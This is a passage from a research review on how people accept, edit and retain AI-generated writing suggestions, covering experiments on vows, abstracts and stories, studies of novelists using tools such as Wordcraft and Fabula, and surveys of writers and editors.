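The experiment can't show that bullet points influence writers less than complete answers do, because the tasks also differed and bullet points contain less finished prose to borrow. When Welzel and Vincent asked people whether they had used the suggestion, 22 reported using the bullet points and only 15 the complete answer, although the groups were almost equal in size. Most described taking direction from the suggestion, and fewer mentioned its wording. A count of shared words would miss ideas that writers took from a suggestion and expressed in completely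 different words.

The researchers also built a text editor that shows the writer these similarities. The writer pastes in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft rise and fall with its similarity to that text. Four students tried it. One worked to bring the bars down, while another saw that they were low and decided to rely on the AI more. The bars made both more aware of the AI's influence but didn't measure whether that influence was good, so a writer trying to lower them might reword a good sentence.

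### Sentences or questions

*Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two forms of suggestion. Fifteen people interested in fiction each outlined two stories in 45-minute sessions. In one session they received possible next sentences, and in the other they received questions that proposed a direction for the plot.

DeepSeek-V3 drafted the suggestions, but 15 other participants decided which ones to send and when. They could see the writer's screen and face and hear the writer think aloud, and some waited for a frown or a long pause before sending one. The writers therefore had a much more attentive assistant than most software could provide.

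Writers felt more in control, and felt more strongly that the story was their own, when the model gave them questions instead of next sentences. They also found the work more mentally demanding and felt more rushed. A writer can put a suggested sentence straight into the draft but has to work out how to respond to a question. Across the sessions, people who accepted more suggestions tended to report less control.

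A single acceptance rate can't cover both sentences and questions, because clicking "Apply" on a sentence added it to the story, while clicking "Like" on a question left the story unchanged. Yin and colleagues also report acceptance on a standardized scale, which shows whether a writer accepted more or less than average but not what percentage they accepted.

The study's measure of creativity is a poor guide to whether the stories improved. Every ten seconds, the program compared the words in the new text with those in the text before it:

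> D(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / Q(k)]

Here *P(k)* is the frequency of word *k* in the new text, and *Q(k)* is its frequency in the earlier text. The score is high when the writer uses many words that were rare in the earlier text. A plot twist can raise the score, but so can a pointless digression.

The researchers measured how much the AI had inspired the writer by dividing the creativity score by the similarity between the suggestions and what the writer wrote next. A high ratio was associated with both a strong sense of control and a large perceived contribution from the AI. But ignoring every suggestion also raises the ratio, because the writer's text will then be unlike the suggestions. The experiment is better evidence about how the two forms feel to writers than about which produces better fiction.

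The best form for an editing suggestion probably depends on the problem. A question such as "What does Marta lose if the farm is sold?" could help an author rethink a scene without giving her the answer, but asking her whether "fathers" needs an apostrophe would just waste her time.

### Why people accept

People probably accept suggestions unchecked partly because checking takes effort. Participants in the InkSync experiments took an average of 44 seconds to verify an edit. In the task with warnings, they received about six suggestions in five minutes, so checking them all would have taken about four and a half minutes. They started two checks on average. People kept out more errors when they had ready-made search queries, which made checking easier. But the warnings arrived at the same time as the queries, so it's unclear from this experiment whether people needed an easier check or just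 a reminder.

Accepting a suggestion also takes less effort than writing an alternative. One participant in Bhat and colleagues' study found it easier to read a sentence and decide whether to agree with it than to come up with one. Polished prose made accepting suggestions more tempting, and another participant took the well-made sentences as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. An editor is similarly tempted to accept a rewrite that reads beautifully but changes what the character meant.

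Timing may matter because it determines whether people form an opinion before they see the model's. The teaching assistants said they judged the essay before looking at the AI's verdict. The people writing about social media often saw a suggestion before they had finished a thought. This could explain why suggestions steered them so easily, but neither study varied only the timing. Suggestions can also come too late. One writer in Yin and colleagues' study complained that ideas for new plot turns arrived after the story had moved on.

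These experiments are weak evidence about the effect of expertise, because none of them gave experts and beginners the same suggestions and compared what they accepted. The teaching assistants, who had top grades in the course and a semester of training, overturned thousands of the AI's judgments. InkSync's participants, who were working with unfamiliar countries, accepted most of the false claims. Expertise probably helped the assistants, but they also had a detailed rubric, and their AI had not been instructed to mislead them. A trained writer in Bhat and colleagues' study disliked the suggestions so much that they typed quickly to stop them from appearing, but that is only one person.

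The default setting is another possible cause. FeedbackWriter's designers left the comment boxes empty to discourage assistants from relying too much on the AI, but the AI's judgments counted unless someone changed them. The 89% acceptance rate for judgments may therefore include judgments that assistants barely looked at. Researchers could test this by leaving the judgment blank for some randomly chosen assistants and checking whether they reach the same verdict.

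### Why style has no simple error rate

For factual suggestions, researchers can calculate how often people accept errors:

> error acceptance rate = wrong suggestions accepted ÷ wrong suggestions offered

In the InkSync experiment, this was about 77% without warnings. It can be calculated because the facts, such as the zoo's closure in 2017, don't depend on who is editing or which sentences they like.

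Whether a suggestion about style is right depends on the novel. Replacing a long description of sobbing with "She cried" may improve one novel but weaken another whose narrator is funny because he can't stop exaggerating.

A panel of judges can substitute, but a small panel will often agree by chance. If five judges choose between an original sentence and an edited one by tossing a coin, at least four of them will agree 37.5% of the time. Requiring all five to agree lowers this to about 6%. With nine judges, at least eight will agree about 4% of the time.

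A study of literary editing could start with unpublished manuscripts and a fixed set of model suggestions. A panel of experienced editors would read each passage with and without the change, without knowing which version was the original. The author would separately mark any change that altered the intended meaning. Suppose the panel clearly prefers the edit for 90 of 200 suggestions, prefers the original for 40, and splits on the other 70. The researchers could then give the same 200 suggestions to a different group of editors and count how many of the 40 harmful edits they accept and how many of the 90 helpful edits they reject. The 70 disputed suggestions would count as matters of taste.

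To test explanations for why editors accept suggestions, researchers could randomly vary one condition at a time. For example, half the editors might see the suggestions only after marking the passages they would change themselves. Another group should edit the same chapters without suggestions, so that readers can compare the finished versions without knowing which editors had seen suggestions. Judging each suggestion separately wouldn't be enough, because many small changes that each seem harmless can together make a chapter sound like someone else wrote it.

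## Experiments on how much of a model's draft survives human editing

In post-editing, a person starts with the model's complete draft and has to find what should be cut. Experiments measure how much of the draft people keep, and some also test whether people notice how much they are keeping.

### Vows, apologies and a score for style

Baumler and colleagues chose personal writing because people care whether it sounds like them. Each participant picked six tasks from a list of eight and wrote two alone. For the other four, they typed a few details, such as where a couple met, and OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words. They then spent at least two minutes editing each draft to sound like themselves.

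The researchers recruited 100 people and analyzed data from 81. They excluded anyone who didn't finish or who never changed a draft, so the results leave out the least active editors.

To measure style, the researchers used LUAR, a program that gives similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author. They had tested six such programs on the participants' unassisted writing. Given one text, each program had to pick out the same person's other text from 81 candidates. LUAR ranked the right one first 45% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing, so it clearly detects something individual in a person's writing but is often wrong.

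On the tasks where style mattered most to participants, editing raised the drafts' similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56. It lowered the similarity to model-written text from about 0.73 to 0.69. These changes are hard to interpret without knowing how much the scores normally vary, so the researchers report effect sizes:

> effect size = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation of the scores

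The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average. An effect size of 0.55 means the averages are a little over half a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen edited draft would score higher than a randomly chosen unedited one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

| Finding | Effect size | Same result in a random pair |
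|---|---|---|
| Editing brought drafts closer to the person's own style | 0.55 | 65% |
| Editing took drafts further from the model's style | 0.41 | 61% |
| Edited drafts were still closer to model text than to the person's own writing | 1.43 | 84% |
| Different people's edited drafts were more alike than their unassisted texts | 1.42 | 84% |

The last column is a conversion that assumes normal distributions. People's edits moved the drafts further towards their own styles than towards other participants' styles. But the parts they left alone had much in common, and one person's edited draft was usually more like another participant's edited draft than like that person's own unassisted writing.

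Two examples show the range. One person changed about a third of the words in an apology for shouting at a friend in a restaurant. They switched to British spelling and admitted to "causing a bit of a scene". The edited letter was much closer to their own style. Another person changed about a tenth of their wedding vows. They replaced "My love" with "My soon to be husband" but kept the road trips at dawn and the cozy nights on the couch. By LUAR's measure, the edited vows were very slightly further from the writer's own style than the draft was.

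### Why the drafts still felt personal

Participants rated their edited drafts as true to their style as the pieces they had written alone (an effect size of 0.01). When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the model's draft unchanged.

One explanation is that participants removed the signs of machine writing they had heard about and didn't notice how much of the model's style was left. They removed 23% of the em dashes, which many people now associate with AI. But they deleted words such as "exploring" and "guiding" only twice each, although these words were common in the drafts and almost absent from the unassisted texts.

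Alternatively, the score may depend on features that writers don't care about. One participant added two lines to a draft, with "another" misspelled and no spaces after the commas. The draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80, then fell to 0.70 when the researchers corrected the typing. This person often left out the space after a comma, so LUAR correctly detected a personal habit, but few writers would call it their voice. A copyeditor would add the missing spaces, and the score would fall as if the draft had lost some of the writer's style.

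Across all the drafts, the participants' ratings were only weakly correlated with LUAR's scores (0.244, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Writers probably missed some of the model-like phrasing, and the scores probably also reflect features that don't matter to them. To separate these explanations, researchers could highlight the most model-like phrases that remain and ask the writer whether to keep them. Writers would change the phrases they had missed and keep the ones that don't bother them.

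Baumler and colleagues didn't ask any readers, so the scores and self-ratings don't show how the vows would sound to someone who knows the groom well. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because it used only two unassisted texts per person, written for different tasks from the edited drafts. The unassisted texts also scored much lower on an automated measure of grammar, so some of the distance may come from the edited drafts' better grammar.

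### Many people starting from similar drafts

Short stories show the same loss of variety as the vows, and a writer can't see this loss by looking only at her own text. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026), 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. Half wrote alone, and half could use GPT-5 mini however they liked after planning the story without it. Of those with the model, 91% asked for at least one complete draft.

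The drafts were strikingly alike, and many began with some version of "I woke up". People rarely submitted them unchanged. They edited the text and sent the model more specific requests, which made the variety of the stories much closer to that of stories written without AI. On most of the study's measures, though, the stories written with AI were still more alike.

Participants with more experience of AI relied on its text more and produced more uniform work. Familiarity with these tools may therefore make people faster without making them better at avoiding the patterns typical of the model's writing.

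This loss of variety may not harm a single author. A story that begins "I woke up" may be perfectly good, and its author has no reason to change the opening. But a magazine editor who receives forty stories that begin this way will see the problem.

### Abstracts with the source hidden or disclosed

People may also edit a text differently depending on who they think wrote it. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, tested this with scientific abstracts. They had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each of 45 published computer-science papers. Then 297 people with a background in the subject each edited three abstracts. Some edited the published versions and others edited GPT-4o's, and half of the participants were told the source.

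The editors received $15, plus another $15 if one of their abstracts, chosen at random, won over at least two of three reviewers. The 159 reviewers didn't know who or what had written the starting text.

| Starting text | Source | Average edit distance (characters) | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | Hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
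| GPT-4o | Disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

When the source was hidden, people changed the machine-written abstracts less than the human-written ones. They also found the machine abstracts easier to read, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they changed it. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the machine abstracts more than the human ones. They may have seen problems despite the fluent writing, but the study didn't check whether their extra edits were improvements.

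Telling people that a human had written the abstract made them edit it less, perhaps out of deference. Disclosing that a machine had written it made no statistically significant difference. The paper concludes that people edited machine-written abstracts more when they knew the source, but its averages show that they edited them less.

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant, but the scoring makes it hard to judge whether a lightly edited machine abstract is as good as a human one. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 meant equally good, and only a score above 50 counted as acceptance. If an editor had left a published abstract unchanged, a fair reviewer would have given it 50, which counted as a rejection. This rule may partly explain why Hazra and colleagues found that more heavily edited abstracts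 did better. The reviewers also never scored GPT-4o's abstracts before editing, so the experiment can't show whether the editing helped.

Much of the machine's style survived editing. The AI detector Pangram still classified 82% of the edited machine abstracts as AI when the source was hidden and 77% when it was disclosed.

### What the keystrokes add

*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 869 editing sessions in which software recorded every keystroke. The sessions contain 236,033 small edits, which the study groups into bursts, starting a new burst when the editor paused for more than two seconds or moved to another part of the text. About 30% of the bursts mainly replaced words, 28% added text, 23% cut it, and 19% reworked larger stretches.

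The logs preserve the order of the edits, but the published results don't establish a typical sequence, such as cutting first and polishing later. They give more information about where people edited and what kind of change they made.

When editors with at least a master's degree learned that AI had written an abstract, reworking fell from 38% to 22% of their editing bursts, while replacing words rose from 22% to 41%. Learning that a human had written the abstract had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this pattern to a stigma against AI writing. These editors may have thought a machine's draft wasn't worth rebuilding, or that it only needed different words, but the keystroke data can't show which.

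The researchers also scored the abstracts on features such as how clearly each sentence shows who does what. Before editing, the machine abstracts had clearer sentences, while the human ones held together better from one sentence to the next. Both differences remained after editing. As with the vows, people changed many words without removing the overall difference between human and machine text.

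Weak passages scored higher after editing and the strongest ones scored lower, but this would happen to some extent even if the edits were random. A passage with an exceptionally high score has more room to fall than to rise, and part of its score may be luck. The scores also come from a program that counts features such as passive verbs, and no reader judged whether the strong passages had become worse.

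### Suggestions that writers can't use as they are

If smooth text discourages editing, a tool could encourage it by offering rougher text. Zhou and Sterman (2024) tried this in *Ai.llude* with 27 mostly young creative writers, who worked on short stories for about an hour. The tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo to offer two kinds of suggestion. One continued the story in fluent prose. The other combined four unrelated fragments: a plot event, a setting detail, a background event and a whimsical line.

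On average, 60% of the words in a fluent suggestion stayed in the final story, compared with 16% for the fragments. Writers also edited the fragments more, averaging 795 insertions and deletions, compared with 444 for the fluent text. Several used the fluent text to keep going when they were stuck, and the fragments to consider where the story might go.

The design itself causes some of the drop in retention. A writer who picks one of four equally long fragments and keeps every word of it has a retention of only 25%. The higher number of edits is therefore better evidence that the fragments made people work on the text.

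High retention can also hide a big change. In one story, the model suggested that the nervous narrator straighten his tie and walk into a cozy diner for a blind date. The writer kept nearly all of it but made it a spy story by inserting a long passage in the middle, in which a pager goes off and the narrator turns out to have a lifelong nemesis working for the other side.

Conversely, some writers deleted the fragments completely but kept an idea from them, so measuring retention would show no influence. In Welzel and Vincent's experiment, participants' answers matched the attitudes a suggestion expressed towards particular topics more closely when they had seen the suggestion (0.092 on average across both tasks) than when they hadn't (0.040). On the creative task, this was the only measure of similarity that rose significantly.

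Zhou and Sterman found only a weak and inconclusive link between rewriting and a sense of ownership. Writers thought the fragments were worse than the fluent suggestions, and nobody compared the quality of the finished stories. An earlier version without punctuation was so hard to read that the researchers abandoned it. Deliberately bad prose would be a nuisance in line editing, but four rough ideas might be more useful than one polished paragraph to an author stuck on a scene.

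### A good draft or an inattentive editor

Light editing can mean that the draft was good or that the editor wasn't paying attention. Both could be true in the abstract experiment, because readable text may need fewer changes and may also stop people from looking for problems.

Jo and Raghavan offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Those rewarded for originality copied less of the model's text word for word. Their writing was also more varied, but while this difference was clear in a second experiment with 400 product pitches, it was not statistically significant in the smaller one with stories. At least some of the model's wording therefore survives because people have no strong reason to remove it.

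But the other group wasn't necessarily careless, because changing the reward also changes what counts as a good draft. A conventional story may be what someone needs for a good grade but useless to someone trying to stand out.

A better design would vary the quality of the draft while keeping the editor's goal the same. Suppose each editor receives two similar drafts in random order. One is sound, and the other contains ten faults that a separate panel has agreed on. The results might look like this:

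| | Changes to sound draft | Changes to faulty draft | Faults fixed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful editor | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Inattentive editor | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The two editors look identical on the sound draft, and only the faulty draft shows that the second editor was barely reading. Readers should also compare each draft before and after editing without knowing which version is which, because an editor can make thirteen changes and still leave the text worse. Professional editors' revisions of model-written paragraphs have been compared this way, but the edited vows and abstracts have not.

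### From vows and abstracts to a novel

The vows are the more useful guide to fiction because their writers wanted a personal voice. They suggest that a novelist who starts from a model's draft could leave much of its style in place and be happy with the result, but they can't show how much would remain. The participants worked on short texts that nobody would ever receive, whereas a novelist may revise a chapter for months and then send it to an editor. But small oversights also have far more room to accumulate in a novel. If one stock phrase were left in every 150 words, about the length of a set of vows, a 90,000-word novel would contain 600 of them.

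Abstracts are a much poorer guide to how people edit fiction. A paper's findings determine what its abstract has to say, and scientists rarely mind if it sounds like other abstracts, whereas sounding like other novels is a flaw in a novel even if every sentence is clear.

The closest evidence from a published novel comes from translation. In *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation*, Castaldo, Monti and Castilho (2026) analyzed 121 segments of Margaret Atwood's *Oryx and Crake* that three models had translated into Italian and professional literary translators had then edited. They used a list of words associated with emotions to find the twenty most intense sentences in the published human translation, then checked whether the other versions were about as intense at those points.

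Before editing, GPT-3.5's translation matched five of these sentences, and GPT-4's and Mistral's matched six each. After editing, GPT-3.5's matched eight, GPT-4's seven and Mistral's four. The paper's percentages for these counts don't fit a total of twenty. It gives eight as 62%, for example, instead of 40%. It is therefore unclear whether editing restored most of the peaks in the two GPT translations, but some were still missing from every version. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that the translators who edited Mistral's weaker draft had to focus on basic errors and had less attention left for the emotion.

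With so few sentences, a difference of one or two could be chance. A word list can also miss emotion conveyed in plain words, and another human translator might have placed the emotion elsewhere. These translators could also check the draft against Atwood's original to see what it had lost. A novelist who starts from a model's draft has no original to check, only her own idea of how the scene should sound, and the draft may already have changed that idea.

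## Studies of professional writers using these tools

A novelist working on her own book has more at stake than a paid study participant polishing a short text. Researchers have watched experienced writers use these tools, collected their journals and logged their requests. The groups of writers are small, and most of the tools they tried plan or draft text as well as edit it.

### An hour with GPT-2, eight weeks with LaMDA

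In *How Novelists Use Generative Language Models* (2020), Calderwood, Qiu and colleagues watched four published novelists for about an hour each. The novelists used two websites running GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that could only continue a text. One site generated an uneditable passage about as long as the writer's own. The other suggested three phrases, usually of one to ten words, and inserted the one the writer chose as editable text. The researchers recorded the sessions, all the writing, and whether the novelist accepted each suggestion.

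When they had to write the best piece they could, all four writers chose the short phrases over the long passages, mostly because the long passages were harder to control. They followed the model's new characters and plot turns more readily in fresh exercises than in stories they had already planned. Such suggestions may therefore be less useful in editing, since a finished manuscript leaves little unplanned. The novelist who rejected the most suggestions was also the most positive about the tool. He compared asking for a suggestion to flipping a coin and realizing which side you had hoped for.

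For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) gave 13 published writers eight weeks to write a story of 1,000 to 1,500 words. The writers used Wordcraft, a text editor from Google that ran on the company's LaMDA model. Wordcraft could continue a story, elaborate on or rewrite a selected passage, and answer questions in a chat. Each writer kept a journal and gave two 45-minute interviews.

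The writers in the workshop used the tool in different ways. Some treated the workshop as a challenge to build a story largely from generated text, while others took ideas and a few phrases. The novelist Robin Sloan confined the generated text to particular sections of his story.

Some of Wordcraft's faults came from its prompts, which the writers couldn't see. Several examples in those prompts mentioned someone called Sarah, and Wordcraft tried to put a Sarah into every participant's story.

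### Planning, drafting and reviewing

In a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 by Chakrabarty and colleagues, 17 graduate students of creative writing produced 30 stories, with three hours for each story. The "n=30" in the abstract is the number of stories. The researchers logged every request and reply, then sorted the requests into planning, reviewing and "translation", their term for putting ideas into words.

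| Type of request | Example | What happened to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Why might a dog and its owner become estranged? | 7 of the 10 replies that writers used least |
| Translation | Rewrite this sentence with richer imagery | 9 of the 10 replies that writers used most |
| Reviewing | Would the story work better in the first person? | Not measured, because feedback isn't meant for the page |

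Most of the requests were for translation, and a relatively large share were for feedback. But the researchers had encouraged the students to explore what the model could do, so some requests were probably experiments. Retention also understates the value of planning, since a rejected idea can still influence the story.

The model's opening draft was less useful, and in half of the stories less than 35% of it survived. In the survey afterwards, the students unanimously liked being able to ask for feedback, though many wanted it on a particular passage instead of the whole story. One called the model "most helpful as an editing tool rather than as an idea generator". Most participants rated the model only "somewhat helpful", and 21.4% chose "hardly helpful". No whole number of the 17 writers or 30 stories gives that percentage, so some answers may be missing.

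### From human helpers to a model

In *INSPO*, Huang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) gave eight creative writers a text editor called Inspo, which six used for a week and two for three days. Writers could mark part of a draft and request ideas from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, from a model that predicted later events in the story, or from GPT-3, which could suggest a plot or continue the text. The editor logged keystrokes, clicks and when a writer opened each suggestion.

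Crowd workers received 28.6% of the requests in the first quarter of the study and 11% to 13% in each later quarter. The eight writers made only 173 requests, so these percentages are based on few decisions, but the interviews help explain them. GPT-3 typically answered in eight or nine seconds, while half of the crowd requests took almost an hour or longer. Writers never read the replies to 11 of their 30 crowd requests.

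The writers using Inspo gradually relied less on crowd workers, though some valued their help. One appreciated hearing from "an actual reader" whether the story made sense. A novelist may be similarly tempted to use a model if it replies in a minute and her editor takes a month. But the comparison is limited, because Inspo's helpers supplied plot ideas rather than edits, and a crowd worker is a poor substitute for an editor who knows the book.

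Some writers also used the tool to confirm decisions they had already made. One asked whether a character should confess a lie to her brother, and the reply matched the writer's plan. Such agreement can feel like a second opinion, but the model may have just followed the direction of the draft.

### Three complaints and the newer models

Participants in early studies complained of bland prose, lost consistency and weak feedback. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent study of all three problems. In it, developers at Google DeepMind evaluated their own story-writing tool, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025. They interviewed 18 experts for an hour each and held three-hour sessions with 25 writers, who tried the tool, filled in a questionnaire and joined a group discussion. One person did both, so there were 42 participants in total, most of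 whom worked in theatre, television or film.

Nearly all the Wordcraft writers noticed a bland default voice. The students using GPT-3.5 complained of clichés and uplifting endings. In one horror story, the model gave an attacking alligator "a look of sadness in its eyes", and the writer had to ask for unreadable alligators. Fabula's writers often praised its handling of scenes and structure but called its writing "generic" and "corny". Attempts to imitate Brecht and Pinter failed. One writer found most of the output inspiring, but thought this was because they had put in so much of their own material.

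A prompted model from 2025 therefore still produced bland writing. Blandness isn't inevitable, since expert readers preferred short passages from a model trained on one author's books to other writers' imitations of that author. Fabula's developers have since moved it to Gemini 3 models, but they don't report whether the writers' complaints changed.

The reasons these tools lose consistency have partly changed. The two GPT-2 websites could use at most the last 256 tokens of text, and Wordcraft's LaMDA could take in 1,024. GPT-3.5's limit was 4,096, so one student had to split a 4,290-word mystery into three acts. Fabula used Gemini 2.5, whose limit is many times the length of a script, but it still failed to carry changes forward. After one writer revised scene three so that a character was locked up, the character was still free in scene six.

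Other Fabula users had the opposite problem. Adding one character could disturb the whole plot. The developers responded by introducing a lock that protects chosen parts of the story plan. Both faults matter to an editor, who needs a change to reach every scene that depends on it and no others.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* said in late 2025 that models couldn't yet keep a long narrative coherent on their own, but eventually would. Wan and Chen's agent has since written stories of 100,000 words, though they still contain about seven contradictions per 10,000 words. The problem was first attributed to models' short memory, but it has persisted as their memory has grown.

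Feedback has improved more clearly. Wole Talabi, one of the Wordcraft writers, wanted to ask the chatbot, as he would a human reader, which parts of a story needed more detail, but it couldn't answer coherently. A year later, the students found GPT-3.5's feedback useful, if often conventional. Rashkin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Benharrak and colleagues in which models' feedback was promising but could be wordy, generic and repetitive. In Rashkin and colleagues' own tests, models usually gave sensible advice but often missed the biggest problem.

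One Fabula user said that "the most helpful output was the analysis of what I wrote". The developers then added a chatbot that critiques scripts, and showed three theatre makers its critique of *Plan 9 from Outer Space*. The theatre makers liked its advice on the weakest character. But the film is famous for being bad, so a model could have learned about its faults in training, which makes it a much easier test than an unpublished script.

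The chatbot's criticism also draws on guidelines from writing manuals, such as a clear climax and escalating stakes. Several of the experts wanted more absurdity and surprise, and one playwright objected to planning what an audience should feel. A tool that checks plays against these guidelines could flag a playwright's best decision as a fault.

### Where writers draw the line

Many writers accept a model's help with material around the story but want to write the story themselves. One Fabula participant wanted the tool "to help me write as opposed to writing it in my place". A television writer would move a generated first draft into ordinary scriptwriting software and rewrite the dialogue. Another participant feared being left only to judge what was good or bad.

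Writers set different limits on AI's role. One of the 2023 students welcomed a thesaurus, feedback and small ideas, but didn't want to lose the challenge of writing. Another thought a story with any contribution from AI was no longer "writing", and called it a game or an experiment.

Park, Park and Lim (2026) designed *Constella* to stay within this limit, so none of its output is meant to go straight into the story. The tool suggests new characters connected to existing ones, writes diary entries for several characters on the same theme, and has the characters comment on each other's entries. Park, Park and Lim interviewed 14 writers about creating a cast of characters, then had 11 writers use the tool for seven or eight days.

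In the novel about Marta and Tom, the author could ask for diary entries from both characters for the night after the sale. If the entries sound alike, she may realize she hasn't given them different ways of being angry. Writers in the study used such comparisons to find new scenes and paid attention to characters who might otherwise have remained underdeveloped. They also felt they were still in charge of the work.

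That is close to what a developmental editor does for underdeveloped supporting characters, but Constella was a planning tool, and its results don't show whether the finished stories improved. The model also invents the diaries, so if Tom's entry mentions a gambling debt, the author has to decide whether the debt exists in the novel.

Writers don't always keep to the limits they describe. One of the 2023 students was so possessive about prose style that they did little work in the box containing the model's draft. Another often went along with the model's story because it was "unpleasant to reinsert myself" and easier to ask for another version. Interviews alone would miss some of this, so it helps to log what writers do.

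### Is revision the safe place?

In the questionnaire and Reddit discussions that Zhao and colleagues analyzed, writers generally resisted help with putting ideas into words, but many used software to revise. One writer found it insulting when a machine tried to write for them. Another described revision, developmental editing and copyediting as the slowest and most tedious part of the work. A third used AI for the first polish to avoid pushing friends to read an early draft.

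*Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) reports similar uses among participants who ranged from beginners to professionals. They described asking models to give feedback on outlines, find the right word, and rewrite a sentence that "sounds weird or tedious". On this view, revision is relatively safe because the author has already decided what to say.

One of the writers in the questionnaire complained that ChatGPT's revisions didn't sound like them, even when they supplied a sample of their writing. Models measurably change the style of people's prose when they revise it, which gives the complaint some support. A novelist's voice consists largely of choices about wording and rhythm, which a line edit changes.

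The studies disagree partly because they count different things as revision. Zhao and colleagues include grammar checkers such as Grammarly, so a writer who uses software to revise may not be letting ChatGPT rewrite a chapter. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted rewriting an existing sentence as putting ideas into words, although many novelists would call it revision. A writer could therefore welcome help with revision in one study and refuse it in the other without changing her mind.

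A clearer distinction is whether the model's wording enters the book. If a tool points out that three sentences in a row begin with "She", Marta's author can fix them in her own way. If it supplies three new sentences, they also affect the rhythm in ways she may not notice. *TombWriter* (2026), a paper about another co-writing tool, likewise describes writers who preferred software that highlights inconsistencies to software that rewrites.

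A model's comments can still change a book. One of the 2023 students found that GPT-3.5 criticized any story that was neither happy nor entirely fatalistic. An author who followed that advice could write every word of the new ending herself, but the idea of how the story should end would come from the model.

Revision with a language model is safest when the author can check a specific problem and choose her own fix. The most obvious risk is that sentences the model rewrites will lose her voice. Its advice about structure can also pull the book away from what she intended, which is harder to notice.

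### What a dozen volunteers can show

Small studies are good at discovering why people do things. Suppose one writer in five refuses rewrites for a particular reason. A random group of 13 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

> 1 − 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.95

The same 13 writers are much less useful for estimating how common the reason is. If nine of them complained of bland prose, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share among all writers would run from about 39% to 91%, and that assumes a random sample, which none of these studies had.

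Fabula's researchers recruited through personal networks and asked participants to suggest others. The 2023 study required some familiarity with generative AI, which probably attracted people who were already curious about it. Zhao and colleagues first advertised their questionnaire publicly and received more than 400 responses, but only four remained after they removed those that were incomplete or appeared to be AI-generated. They found most of their final 22 participants through private writing groups, and 18 of the 22 lived in Canada.

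Larger surveys can show patterns across many writers, although they lose much of the detail about how people work. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 writing professionals and found, for example, a link between treating AI as a collaborator and reporting both higher productivity and declining skills.

A three-hour session can record a writer's first impression of a tool, but it can't show whether the writer will still want it months later. *TombWriter* summarizes a seven-month study by Grigis and De Angeli in which professional playwrights used AI throughout and still felt that the creative effort was their own. Most eventually rejected the technology as unsuitable for writing plays.

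Attitudes can also change long after a study ends. In August 2026, a Bluesky post about the Wordcraft workshop led to calls for a boycott of all 13 participants, according to Engadget's *Authors face backlash for participation in 2022 Google AI study*. Eugenia Triantafyllou, who praised the tool's supply of ideas in 2022, said she had come to hate language models and would not join such a study again. Talabi had also rejected language models. Writers who fear a similar reaction may decline to join future studies, which would leave the samples even more dominated by enthusiasts.

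### The missing study of editors

Nearly all of these participants were working on their own stories. A search of the research archive arXiv found no study of professional editors using a model on a book-length manuscript.

The 25 experienced editors who worked for Artemova and colleagues are the nearest large group. They fact-checked, edited and proofread one model response at a time, and could skip any that needed too much work. Two lead editors checked each submission. But the texts were short and written by a model, so the editors had no author to consult and no earlier chapters to keep track of. The four Australian editors who tested ChatGPT worked on a human author's text, but it was only a short story.

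Studies of authors can't fill the gap in research on editors. A novelist can reject a rewrite because it doesn't sound like her, and nobody is better placed to judge that. Her editor has to infer her voice from the manuscript, and reading the model's rewrites may distort the editor's sense of it.

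## Surveys, usage logs and reported cases from publishing

Surveys have covered far more working editors than those studies, but most of their questions are about what people use AI for and how they feel about it.

### Editors, writers and novelists who use a model

Bernoff (2025), in *A.I. and the Writing Profession*, surveyed 1,190 writing professionals and, separately, 291 fiction authors. The agency Gotham Ghostwriters paid for the survey. Respondents said how often they used AI tools for writing, editing or research:

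| Group | At least sometimes | Daily |
|---|---|---|
| All writing professionals | 61% | 26% |
| Content editors | 61% | 19% |
| Copy editors | 33% | 9% |
| Fiction authors | 42% | 23% |

Copy editors used AI less than people in any of the other ten professions Bernoff compares. The survey included few copy editors, so their true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The table also counts any use of AI, so some of these copy editors may look things up with a chatbot but never enter a client's text into it. "Content editor" is also a broad title that probably includes people who edit company blogs as well as people who edit books.

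The questions about particular tasks are more relevant to editing. Of the writing professionals who use AI, 51% at least sometimes have it look for flaws and inconsistencies in their writing, and 63% have it generate text that they then edit. These are about 31% and 38% of all the writing professionals, so outside fiction, editing a model's text seems to be slightly more common than asking a model to find faults.

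Few British novelists use AI for editing. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* describes a survey that Clementine Collett ran between February and May 2025. It covered 258 published novelists and 74 industry professionals (32 literary agents and 42 people working in fiction publishing). About 8% of the novelists, or roughly 20 people, used AI to edit text they had written without it. A third used AI somewhere in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as finding information.

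Collett also asked how they felt about each use, and 43% were "extremely negative" about using AI to edit, compared with 30% for looking up facts and 87% for writing even short sections of a novel. The university's announcement gives no separate figure for how many of the agents and publishing staff edit with AI.

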